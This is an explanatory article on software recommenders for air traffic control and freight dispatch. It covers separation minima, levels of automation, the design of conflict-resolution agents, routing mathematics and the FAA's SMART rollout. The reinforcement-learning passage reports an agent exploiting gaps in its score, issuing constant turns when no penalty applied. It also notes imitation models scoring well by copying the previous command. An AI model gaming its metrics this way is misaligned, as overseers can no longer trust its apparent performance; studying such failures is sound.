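# AI recommenders in air traffic management and logistics dispatch, and the limits of human oversight

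## How air traffic and freight are controlled, and where software gives advice

In air traffic management and freight dispatch, a recommender is software that proposes a specific action to a person, who may accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The action might be a new heading for one aircraft, a delay for every flight bound for a foggy airport, or a different truck for a load. Some recommenders use machine learning, while others use hand-written rules or mathematical optimisation. The organisations that use them usually keep a person in charge, and part of that person's job is to catch the software's mistakes. How well they can do this depends a good deal on how much time they have and how serious the consequences of a mistake are, both of which differ greatly between air traffic control and truck dispatch.

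### Sectors, controllers and separation

Air traffic control agencies divide their airspace into sectors, which are blocks of air with sides, a floor and a ceiling. One controller, or a small team, is responsible for the traffic in each sector. In the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the service, planners draw sectors to suit the main traffic flows, the altitude bands and the controllers' workload, according to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026). Each sector normally has its own radio frequency for pilots to talk to the controller, and they change frequency when they cross into the next sector. American controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress.

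*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes the work of controllers in two British operations rooms, based on observation and interviews. Controllers belong to a "watch", a group that regularly shares shifts. During a shift, one controller may control the aircraft in a sector while another, the planner, coordinates the movement of aircraft to and from neighbouring sectors. Traffic patterns differ between sectors, so controllers have to train and qualify on each sector before working it.

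A controller's first duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. En route, this is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one of the two has to hold, so an airliner may fly directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher. The minimums vary with place and equipment. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of its handbook for controllers, permits 3 miles near airports when the radar antenna is close enough and requires 10 miles at or above 60,000 feet. A small aircraft landing behind a heavy one needs 6 miles because of the heavy aircraft's turbulent wake. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where most airliners cruise, the 1,000-foot minimum applies to aircraft that meet the conditions in the FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation,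 which means that two aircraft are forecast to come closer than the rules allow, but not necessarily to collide.

Good controllers do more than keep aircraft the minimum distance apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, teaches trainees to choose instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller issues nothing further. For example, if an aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path, the trainee clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and lifts the limit later. If the radio fails in between, the two aircraft still stay apart. Software could satisfy the 5-mile rule in every case and still give advice that an instructor would mark down.

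### Three time horizons

Hours before a conflict could arise, traffic managers compare the number of flights due to use an airport or sector with the number it can take. The FAA's *Section 1. Organizational Missions* describes this task as balancing demand with capacity. The Command Center does it for the whole country, and traffic management units do it for their own areas. If fog cuts an airport from 60 landings an hour to 35, the Command Center can hold flights at their departure airports so that they arrive at a rate the runways can handle. This is called a ground delay program, and the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* lists it alongside ground stops, programs for congested airspace and plans for routing around severe weather. In one of these programs, airlines submit the routes they would accept and their preferences between a longer path and a longer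 wait, which the Command Center takes into account.

In the minutes before a possible loss of separation, the controller is responsible for preventing it. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute, so they would cover the 5-mile minimum separation in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore act early, usually with a small turn or a change of level, and much of their skill is in spotting the problem while a small instruction can still solve it.

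In the last seconds before a possible collision, airline pilots rely on equipment on board instead of controllers on the ground. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates how fast they are closing, and warns the pilots. At the most severe warning level, it also tells them to climb or descend, and it can coordinate this manoeuvre with the equipment on the other aircraft. Although the instruction is called a "resolution advisory", the rules require pilots to follow it even when a controller has told them something else. A collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 showed why the order of precedence matters. One crew obeyed a controller's late instruction to descend while its own equipment was directing it to climb, the other crew descended as its equipment directed, and 71 people died.

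ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, built the same division into the operational concept it presented to its air navigation conference in 2003. The concept has three layers of conflict management: strategic measures, separation provision and collision avoidance. The strategic layer covers airspace design, the sequencing of traffic and the balancing of demand against capacity, which starts with seasonal schedules and continues into the day of operation. Planners may not count collision avoidance when they calculate whether separation provision is safe enough. Separation provision therefore has to meet its safety target without help from collision avoidance, and the same requirement applies to any recommender used in that layer.

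### Dispatch on the road and in the airline

A freight dispatcher assigns vehicles, loads, routes or flight plans and monitors them while they run. The work differs a good deal from trade to trade. Freight has no equivalent of separation in air traffic control.

In long-haul trucking, the dispatcher matches loads to trucks and drivers. A good match keeps the warehouse appointment, avoids a long empty run to the pickup, and complies with the legal limits on driving hours. US law generally allows 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window after 10 hours off duty. Plans usually change during the day. For example, a customer may keep a truck waiting at the loading dock for three hours, so that the driver's next load no longer fits the schedule. Parcel carriers make most of their decisions before the vans leave, when planners or software divide the day's parcels into routes and put the stops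 in order. The dispatcher then handles problems such as breakdowns. When someone departs from the plan, it is often the courier, who drives the stops in a different order.

Airline dispatch is more like air traffic control. American airlines that fly scheduled services must employ licensed dispatchers, who plan each flight's route, fuel and alternate airports. The dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the decision to release the flight, and the dispatcher must cancel or replan it if it can no longer continue safely. But an airline dispatcher looks after only one company's flights, and air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping them apart from other aircraft.

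A bad assignment in trucking or parcel delivery typically leads to empty miles, overtime, a late delivery or a contract penalty. Somebody usually notices within hours and can repair part of the damage. Some assignments are more dangerous, such as a schedule that keeps a tired driver on the road or a route that sends a tall truck under a low bridge. In air traffic control, most errors cause no harm because the margins are wide and a colleague or the pilot catches them. Less often, an error leads to a loss of separation and an investigation, and very rarely to a collision that kills hundreds of people. A freight company can therefore measure the effects of its dispatchers' decisions by adding up the results of thousands of them, but an air traffic agency mostly cannot, because collisions hardly ever happen. Traffic managers fall somewhere between dispatchers and controllers, since their mistakes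 produce delays and unused landing slots, or send more aircraft into a sector than its controller can comfortably handle.

### Displays, alerts, recommenders and automatic controllers

Controllers already use a lot of software, most of which makes no recommendations. One traffic situation can show how the types of software differ. Two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet and 450 knots, one eastbound and one northbound, on tracks that cross. The eastbound aircraft is 60 nautical miles from the crossing point and the northbound one is 63.

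A prediction display extends both tracks forward. The controller can see from it that the aircraft will pass about 2 miles apart in a little over eight minutes, but the display does not label this as a problem.

An alert warns the controller of a problem, and the controller has to work out the solution alone. The software compares the predicted distance between two aircraft with a limit and marks the pair if they are expected to come too close. In the FAA's decision support tool for en route controllers, a predicted minimum distance of 5 miles or less produces a red alert, and one from 5 to about 12 miles produces a yellow alert, according to the definition reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*. A separate function, which the FAA calls "conflict alert", is for situations that need the controller's immediate attention. On final approach, a yellow cone appears on the screen 45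 seconds before a predicted loss of separation, and a red one appears at 24 seconds.

A recommender proposes a solution, such as turning the northbound aircraft 10 degrees left. If the pilot turns at once, the aircraft will pass behind the other one, and the closest distance between them will rise from 2 miles to nearly 10. The controller may accept this advisory, ask for 15 degrees, have one of the aircraft climb instead, or ignore the advisory. But the controller has limited time to decide, because advice that was sound when it appeared can be wrong by the time it is accepted. If the same turn begins four minutes later, the closest distance is only about 6 miles. After six minutes it is about 4, which is a loss of separation.

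An automatic controller would choose the turn and send it to the cockpit without waiting for approval, perhaps over the text link that controllers and pilots already use. Procter and Rouncefield distinguish two ways AI agents might be used in the control room. In one, a person controls the sector and can accept or ignore the agent's recommendations, so the agent is a recommender. In the other, the agent controls the sector and a person supervises, stepping in when its choice looks inappropriate. This is closer to an automatic controller, although it becomes more like a recommender if the software announces each action early enough for the supervisor to stop it.

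Carvell and colleagues describe current tools for the central task of keeping aircraft apart as identifying conflicts and predicting flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". For arrivals, the line between information and advice has been less clear for decades. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes two versions of a spacing tool for final approach. The passive version gave controllers a landing sequence and runway assignments, while the active one added speeds and headings, displayed in the label beside each aircraft on the radar screen. Both versions meet the definition of a recommender, though they didn't need what people now call AI. The Council's panel also urged the development of decision aids for resolving conflicts, and researchers are still trying to bring similar aids into service.

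### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual vocabulary for comparing such tools. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and the choice matters because, in the paper's words, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

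They rate the degree of automation on a ten-level scale from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person is told afterwards, until at level 10 the person is told nothing and has no say.

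| Tool | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Automatic, from radar and other surveillance | Highly automated: the software predicts the conflict | Left to the controller (level 1) | Left to the controller |
| Conflict-resolution advisory | Automatic | Highly automated | One suggestion (level 4) | By the controller's voice, or by the software once the controller approves (level 5) |
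| Route recommendation for a truck or van | Partly automatic; the dispatcher may have news that never reached the database | Highly automated | A short list (level 3) or one route (level 4) | Anything from a phone call to automatic release unless the dispatcher objects (level 6) |

The bottom row shows that the same route, from the same calculation, is at level 4 if the dispatcher has to pass it on to the driver and at level 6 if it is sent automatically after ten minutes. A dispatcher who is busy on the telephone therefore rejects the route by default at level 4 and accepts it by default at level 6. The European Union's aviation safety regulator has since drawn up its own classification of AI levels.

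Some researchers question whether the scheme is worth keeping. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they call the model's predictive value questionable. Their objection is strong when someone wants to use a level to predict how often a controller will miss a bad advisory, because two level 4 advisories can arrive in very different conditions. One may reach a controller who has eight minutes to act and a quiet sector, while the other arrives ninety seconds before a loss of separation, with a dozen more aircraft on the frequency.

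## How a recommender computes its advice

Software that advises a controller on conflicts first predicts where the aircraft will go and finds the pairs that will come too close. It then lists manoeuvres that might separate them, discards those that would create new conflicts, ranks the rest, and shows the controller one or several. Designs differ mainly in how they list and rank the manoeuvres. Software for traffic managers and freight dispatchers works similarly, but with capacity or delivery times instead of separation.

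### From predicted paths to one advisory

*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that carries out these steps with fixed rules. The researchers built it for AWARE, a European research project on an AI assistant for controllers. The tool starts from predicted trajectories, which give each aircraft's position and height at a series of future times. For every pair of aircraft, it finds the closest point of approach up to 15 minutes ahead. It checks all 45 pairs among ten aircraft in less than a second. It tries to solve only the conflicts, but it also reports any pair that will pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet as a "situation of interest".

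For each conflict, the tool tries a short list of manoeuvres on both aircraft. It can send an aircraft straight to a later waypoint on its route, bring forward a planned climb, or move the aircraft up or down by 1,000 or 2,000 feet. It can also stop a climb or descent early, or hold an aircraft level until the other has passed. It does not offer headings or speed changes. The tool calculates the trajectory for each manoeuvre three times, as if the aircraft began it at once, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and checks each version against the surrounding traffic. All three have to be free of conflict. The answer expires after 30 seconds, and the tool calculates again.

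A decision tree then ranks the remaining manoeuvres. Those that cause no later conflict and need no second instruction come first, then those that save distance or fuel, then those with the smallest change of level. If two manoeuvres still tie, the tree selects the one for the aircraft that is farther from the closest point of approach, because that leaves more time.

In one test the team used Swiss traffic from July 2025 and changed the entry times to create conflicts. One airliner was cruising at 37,000 feet, and another was descending to that level from 39,000. They were due to pass 1.5 miles apart in two minutes. The tool evaluated nine manoeuvres and rejected seven, six of them because of a third aircraft at 38,000 feet. The remaining two both sent the cruising airliner directly to a later waypoint, and the tool chose the one with the nearer waypoint. That waypoint lay in the next sector,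 so the controller would also have had to agree the change with a colleague there within those two minutes.

The tool displayed only its first choice, in a small window beside the aircraft, and the controller could accept or cancel it with a mouse click. Many of the nine controllers interviewed wanted several options when they had time to compare them, but some would accept a single option under heavy workload if they trusted the system. When no manoeuvre passed the checks, the tool showed the conflict without a solution and the controller had to work one out.

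### A crossing at right angles

The geometry of a simple conflict shows what the software has to compare. Aircraft A and B are flying level at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles. A is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and B is 36. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 miles a minute, so after *t* minutes A has 40 − 8*t* miles to go and B has 36 − 8*t*. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance *d* between them satisfies

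*d*² = (40 − 8*t*)² + (36 − 8*t*)²

The distance between A and B is smallest when (40 − 8*t*) + (36 − 8*t*) = 0, which gives *t* = 76/16 = 4.75 minutes. B is then 2 miles past the crossing point and A is 2 miles short of it, so they are √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 miles, apart, which is less than the required 5. They will be closer than 5 miles for 44 seconds, starting 4 minutes and 23 seconds from now.

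One remedy is to move either aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet before those 44 seconds begin. This adds almost no distance, but the new level has to be free and may suit the aircraft less well. The other is to keep both at the same level and lengthen one path before the crossing. With equal speeds and tracks at right angles, the closest distance equals the difference between the two distances to go, divided by √2. The difference is now 4 miles, and it has to be 5√2, or about 7.1. A is already due to arrive second, so it needs only 3.1 extra miles. B would need 11.1 extra miles, 4 to lose its lead and 7.1 to fall far enough behind A.

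| Remedy | Extra distance to pass 5 miles apart | Extra distance to pass 7 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| Change the level of either aircraft | Almost none | Almost none |
| Delay A, which arrives second | 3.1 miles (23 seconds) | 5.9 miles (44 seconds) |
| Delay B, which arrives first | 11.1 miles (83 seconds) | 13.9 miles (104 seconds) |

The last column is there because controllers rarely aim for the minimum separation. Those in the AWARE interviews thought an extra 2 to 5 miles was appropriate en route. They would also tend to turn an aircraft, which both delays it and moves the crossing point. If A immediately turns 5 degrees to pass behind B and holds the new heading, the two pass 5.2 miles apart. B would have to turn about 17 degrees to pass behind A.

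### Four ways to choose the manoeuvre

A recommender can compute its advice using expert rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning, or imitation of recorded controller decisions. Project Bluebird, a collaboration between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tried several of these methods in a simulator. Its agent Hawk uses expert rules. According to Carvell and colleagues, the developers based the rules on interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials, and arranged them in a decision tree. The main rules keep aircraft apart. Hawk then applies a second set to shorten each aircraft's path and reduce its time below cruising level. When two aircraft have to exchange levels, for example, Hawk may give each a heading that moves them apart sideways, so that one can climb and the other descend safely. Controllers readily recognise this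 kind of solution because it comes from their own training.

Rules work less well in situations their designers did not foresee. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that rule-based agents generally treat a standard manoeuvre in a familiar geometry as safe, when it may lead to a worse conflict further along the route. Hawk had some of this trouble in its first examination, where instructors found that its short-term plans did not always account for the bigger picture.

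Kent and colleagues try to solve this with Agent Mallard, a rule-based design for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes. It sorts conflicts into 36 classes by the two aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, and each class has a ranked list of manoeuvres. Mallard adds the first manoeuvre to the plan and simulates the whole sector again, up to an hour ahead. The simulations include different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute radio failure. If a new conflict appears, Mallard tries to solve that too. If it has no safe plan after three manoeuvres, it goes back and tries the next manoeuvre on the list. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft, even if a shorter one exists. The team has so far tested it only in simplified scenarios.

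Falcon, Bluebird's optimisation agent, describes each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints with a flight level at each, rather than choosing from a list of standard manoeuvres. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES generates a batch of slightly different plans, scores them for safety and efficiency, and centres the next batch on the best ones. The developers made the agreed exit level a constraint, and Falcon met it throughout its examination.

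Optimisers tend to produce plans that satisfy the mathematics but look odd to a controller. If the objective is to fly as few extra miles as possible while keeping aircraft 5 miles apart, and level changes are not available, the best way to lengthen a path in the crossing above is to delay A by exactly 3.07 miles, which leaves no room for a change in the wind. Kent and colleagues note that such plans can look erratic and may be hard to express in standard radio phrases, and that the search can take too long in a busy sector. Falcon never lost separation in its examination, but instructors found several situations in which its instructions did not ensure the aircraft would stay apart.

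In reinforcement learning, the software practises in a simulator and gradually changes its behaviour to earn a higher score. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained a neural network to guide two aircraft through a sector. Every six seconds it could turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It lost points for leaving the centre of the route, for giving instructions less than a minute apart, and for allowing the aircraft to approach each other. The score for this last item was

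(*d*/150 − 1) × exp(−(*m*/5)²)

where *d* is the current distance between the aircraft and *m* is the predicted closest distance, both in nautical miles. In the crossing example *d* is 54 miles. The score is −0.47 for a predicted miss of 2.8 miles, −0.24 for 5 miles and −0.01 for 10 miles. A plan that only just meets the legal minimum still loses points, so training favours wider margins.

A recommender can behave badly in any respect that its score leaves out. Without the penalty for frequent instructions, the network issued an average of 113 in a half-hour run with two aircraft, and steered left and right almost continually. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5. The team then merged consecutive small turns, so that seven turns of 10 degrees became one of 70, which cut the average to 7.2. In these runs the network only had to follow a route. When it also had to keep the two aircraft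 apart, it issued 81 instructions per run even after merging, and the aircraft lost separation once in 100 runs. The team also criticises earlier studies for leaving out climbs and descents, or for penalising only actual losses of separation and not plans that would fail if the radio failed.

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines reinforcement learning with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into preferences among 27 combinations of heading, speed and level change. It can retain several quite different manoeuvres as options, whereas many earlier networks converge on one and do badly when it becomes unavailable. In the densest traffic, with 48 other aircraft, the aircraft the model controlled reached its destination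 in 94.1% of 1,000 runs. It lost separation in 2.8% of runs and came within 200 metres of another aircraft at the same level in 1.2%. The corresponding rates for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, were 10.7% and 6.4%.

Twelve near-collisions in 1,000 flights would be unacceptable in service. The test was harsh in some ways, since the other aircraft never gave way and the model received information only about the nearest three. But the scoring was lenient. Reaching the destination earned 1 point and a loss of separation subtracted half a point, so a flight that did both could still finish with a positive score.

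Imitation learning trains a recommender to copy an expert, so nobody has to write a score. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses recorded situations and what an expert did in each as training data. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) defines behavioural cloning as supervised learning that minimises the difference between the model's action and the expert's. This appeals in air traffic control because the advice should resemble what a controller would have done. Guleria, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, see that resemblance as the key to making controllers accept the advice.

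Records of real operations are hard to learn from because they contain the controller's instruction but not the conflict it prevented. In *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers' Policy to Resolve Conflicts*, Bastas and Vouros (2023) tried neural networks and decision-tree methods on such records. All of them had difficulty predicting whether the controller would change an aircraft's speed, send it directly to a waypoint or give it headings.

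Renkhoff, in *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, searched 13 weeks of Swedish traffic for conflicts that controllers had prevented. For each controller instruction, the method estimates where the aircraft would have gone without it and looks for others that it would have come close to. It keeps the instruction if the aircraft actually passed farther apart than estimated. This yielded 135 headings and 3,720 level changes. Yet the controllers in the AWARE interviews said they generally prefer turns, direct routes and speed changes, and treat level changes as more intrusive. Many of the level changes in the data were probably routine climbs and descents that happened to increase the distance between aircraft. A model trained on this data might recommend level changes far more often than controllers would like.

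High agreement with an expert can also be misleading. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, a model trained to imitate an expert matched the expert's choice of manoeuvre in 98% of test frames but failed all 60 of its flights. It had learned to repeat the previous command, which is nearly always right in a recording of an expert but doesn't help once the drone has gone off course. A model of an air traffic controller could similarly score well by always predicting no instruction, since controllers give none at most radar updates.

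Language models can imitate controllers too. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the pilot's side of a flight around San Francisco Bay and compared their replies with the real controller's. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sounded like controllers but often got the substance wrong, and their errors accumulated during the conversation. One model answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and passed the pilot to the controller at Hayward. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real ones, it handled the same exchange correctly. The test covered a single flight, and newer models may do better.

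### Delays and reroutes

When an airport or sector is expected to receive more flights than it can handle, a recommender suggests to traffic managers which flights to delay or reroute.

Suppose 45 flights an hour are due at an airport where fog will reduce capacity to 35 for two hours, after which it will return to 60. By the end of the second hour, 20 flights are waiting, and the airport needs another 80 minutes to clear the backlog. Delays total 2,000 minutes across 150 flights. As long as no landing slot goes unused, this total is the same whatever order the flights land in, so the software is deciding which flights wait. A common approach is to give each flight one slot, no earlier than it could arrive, and minimise the sum of each flight's delay multiplied by a weight. The weight might be higher for a flight with many connecting passengers. The software can assess a reroute around a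 crowded sector in the same way. If the reroute adds 12 minutes of flying, it is worthwhile when the delay it avoids outweighs the extra time and fuel.

The number of aircraft is only a rough guide to how much work a sector involves. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents a model trained on about 21,000 traffic snapshots to predict the instructions that aircraft already in a sector will need. A traffic manager could use such a forecast to spot a sector with few aircraft but a lot of work. Developers have also trained models on past flow decisions. Ghazanfari and colleagues mention CHATATC, a conversational model trained on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programs.

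### Routes and orders

Dividing a parcel carrier's stops among its vans and putting them in order is known as the vehicle routing problem. Number the depot 0 and the customers from 1 upwards. Let *x*ᵢⱼₖ be 1 if van *k* drives directly from stop *i* to stop *j*, and 0 if it does not. The predicted driving time is *t*ᵢⱼ, and *L*ⱼ is how many minutes late the delivery to customer *j* will be. The objective is to

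minimise Σ *t*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼₖ + *w* Σ *L*ⱼ

The first sum is the total driving time of all vans and the second is the total lateness. The weight *w* is the number of minutes of driving that the company would accept to avoid one minute of lateness. The main constraints are:

- Exactly one van arrives at each customer, so the sum of *x*ᵢⱼₖ over all *i* and *k* is 1 for every customer *j*.
- A van that arrives at a stop also leaves it, and each van leaves the depot at most once.
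- The parcels on a van do not exceed its capacity *Q*. If customer *j*'s parcels take up *q*ⱼ, the sum of *q*ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼₖ over all *i* and *j* is at most *Q* for every van *k*.
- A van that drives from *i* to *j* cannot arrive before it has finished at *i* and covered the distance. If it reaches *i* at time *T*ᵢ and spends *s*ᵢ minutes there, then *T*ⱼ ≥ *T*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ + *t*ᵢⱼ.
- Lateness *L*ⱼ is at least *T*ⱼ minus the promised time, and never below zero.
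- Every van returns before its driver's shift ends.

Suppose one van must visit three customers, with no deadlines, and return to the depot. The drive from the depot takes 10 minutes to customer A, 15 to B and 20 to C. It takes 10 minutes between A and B, 10 between B and C, and 25 between A and C. If direction does not matter, there are only three possible round trips: A, B, C takes 50 minutes; A, C, B takes 60; and B, A, C takes 70. With 20 customers there are more than a billion billion, so practical software usually starts from a reasonable plan and improves it by moving and swapping stops.

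The driving times are forecasts, often from a model trained on past trips. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* describes the general pattern, in which a model predicts the parameters of a problem and a separate optimiser solves it. A change in one prediction can reorder the trips. If the model predicts 35 minutes between B and C because of evening traffic, the first trip takes 75 minutes and the second 85, so the 70-minute trip goes from the worst of the three to the best.

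Assigning orders to couriers is a simpler problem of the same kind. The software must assign each order to one courier, give no courier more than they can carry, and keep the total predicted time as short as possible. Suppose Ana is 5 minutes from the first order and 7 from the second, while Ben is 6 minutes from the first and 15 from the second. If Ana takes the first order because she is nearer, Ben takes the second and the total is 20 minutes. If Ben takes the first and Ana the second, the total is 13. A dispatcher looking only at the first order might think the software was wrong to pass over Ana.

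### Errors that no ranking can remove

The software checks its candidate manoeuvres against the same forecasts it used to find the conflict, so the check cannot reveal that a forecast is wrong. Suppose the controller follows advice to delay aircraft A by 3.1 miles, and the tailwind along its track is 24 knots stronger than predicted. In five minutes A gains 2 miles, and the two aircraft pass 3.6 miles apart instead of 5. Controllers in the AWARE interviews said they adjust their own estimates using speeds from the radar, because prediction tools with infrequent weather updates often get aircraft positions wrong.

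One response is to test each manoeuvre against many possible futures. The simulator that Project Bluebird uses, described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), can generate a range of realistic flight paths for these tests, but only with the kinds of variation its developers have modelled. Flow advice also depends on forecasts. If the fog clears an hour earlier than predicted, flights still waiting at distant airports cannot arrive in time to use the extra landing slots.

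Other errors come from facts missing from the software. According to Pérez-Castán and colleagues, one sector may hand over aircraft 5 miles apart to a neighbour that requires 10, and some local arrangements exist only as custom. The controllers thought the AWARE prototype covered the formal separation rules but not these arrangements, and did not fully account for speed restrictions. In freight, a customer may phone the dispatcher to say the loading dock is closed. Until someone enters this in the system, every route the software suggests may include a stop where the driver cannot unload.

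The objective can also leave out something that matters to the person using the advice. Controllers in the AWARE study gave the example of a tool that recommends letting two aircraft cross 7 miles apart. This is safe and legal, but where local practice is to leave more room, the controller feels obliged to watch the pair until they have passed, which adds work. The routing formula above adds up the minutes of lateness, so one customer who waits an extra hour counts the same as sixty customers who each wait an extra minute. The company could give long delays more weight by squaring each customer's lateness before adding it up, but someone first has to notice that the same customer keeps getting them.

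## AI advice in air traffic management today

In the autumn of 2026 the FAA began using an AI recommender called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to plan traffic, first around Washington and then across the country. It advises traffic managers on routes and departure times before an area becomes crowded, while controllers remain responsible for separation. Most software that controllers use daily displays information or raises alerts. Systems that would recommend how to keep two aircraft apart are still prototypes or research projects.

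### From contract to nationwide use

On 22 June 2026 the FAA awarded a startup called Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, MeriTalk reported. The contract covers both SMART and a larger platform, Flow Management Data and Services. News reports usually round the figure to $875 million, and some treat it as the price of SMART alone. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), gives no separate price for SMART. It describes the larger platform as the new "technological backbone" of the Command Center and SMART as an enhancement within it. The platform is meant to estimate traffic and capacity across the country from flight plans, airline schedules and position reports. SMART then uses those estimates to suggest better schedules and routes.

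In June the magazine FLYING reported that the FAA planned to start using SMART in September, beginning with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The system went into use on 21 September, 91 days after the contract. The company could build on technology that airlines were already using.

The first version of the FAA's AI data tool ran in "a limited mode" around Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International airports. *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying at a demonstration, "We slow roll this." He added that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas but could expect gradual improvement by the following summer.

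On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, the facilities that control aircraft between airports. Lawmakers had written in October that they understood the Washington phase would begin with a 90-day evaluation before any nationwide deployment. In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) notes that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

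### What SMART takes in and what it recommends

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. Staffing matters because a facility that is short of controllers has to merge sectors, and a merged sector can take fewer aircraft than the two it replaces. According to the FAA, this information was previously in separate systems, and staff often had to consult many screens and spreadsheets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from putting the information on one map rather than from the AI.

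The software forecasts where traffic is heading and compares it with what each airport and area can handle. The FAA says this lets it plan "hours, days and even weeks ahead". The software makes recommendations about departure times and routes. On launch day, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said his staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending the Command Center advice on weather.

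Suppose a sector west of Washington can handle 15 aircraft in a quarter of an hour, and at 2 pm the forecast shows 19 due at 5 pm because storms have closed the routes to the north. Traffic managers could hold four flights at the gate for 25 minutes each, or send them around the south side, which adds 60 nautical miles, or 8 minutes at 450 knots. If the forecast is right, the reroute saves each flight 17 minutes. If the storms weaken by 4 pm, the reroute unnecessarily adds 8 minutes to each flight and four aircraft to the sector to the south.

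The FAA hopes AI will help particularly in bad weather. It currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms, according to a government fact sheet quoted in ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). Storms are irregular in shape, and aircraft might be able to fly safely through narrow gaps between them. But a gap that appears in the forecast may close before an aircraft reaches it.

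Earlier work suggests that such advice takes time to get right. During thunderstorms, New York's traffic managers use a much simpler program, the Route Availability Planning Tool, which marks each departure route red, yellow or green. Its developers spent years adjusting the thresholds between the colours and stopping each route's colour from flickering.

The FAA's descriptions of SMART use the word "conflict" loosely. Bedford speaks of "scheduling conflicts", meaning that more flights are due to use the same airspace or runway at the same time than it can handle. According to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Duffy said at a media event that a notice would let controllers slightly change one aircraft's path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, compared with 15 minutes with existing software.

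No software can reliably predict a loss of separation 90 minutes ahead. If the forecast of an aircraft's ground speed is wrong by 5 knots, the aircraft will be 7.5 miles from its predicted position by then, which is more than the separation minimum. If it takes off ten minutes late, it will be about 75 miles behind. Software can forecast two hours ahead that many flight paths will cross in the same small area, and moving some of them makes conflicts less likely. The controller still has to find and solve the conflicts that remain.

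### The chain of approval

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how a recommendation passes through several groups of people. FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington examine the software's output and propose schedule changes to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center forwards the proposals to the facilities responsible for the airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on them. SMART is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, since nothing happens until people pass its suggestion on.

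The specialists in Washington see conditions across the country and have time to compare alternatives, while local managers are more likely to know that a radio has been unreliable all morning or that a trainee is working the sector to the south. In the example above, local managers might reject the reroute because of the trainee, and they would be right to, even if every number in the forecast was correct. When a reroute makes a flight longer, the airline's dispatcher also has to check that the aircraft carries enough fuel.

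Having several reviewers makes the system safer only if each one checks the recommendations. If the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers each independently caught half of the bad recommendations, one in eight would get through. If the other two groups assumed that the specialists had already checked, and skipped their own checks, half would get through. The lawmakers who wrote to the FAA in October raised the related risk of automation bias, which they thought more likely among overworked staff.

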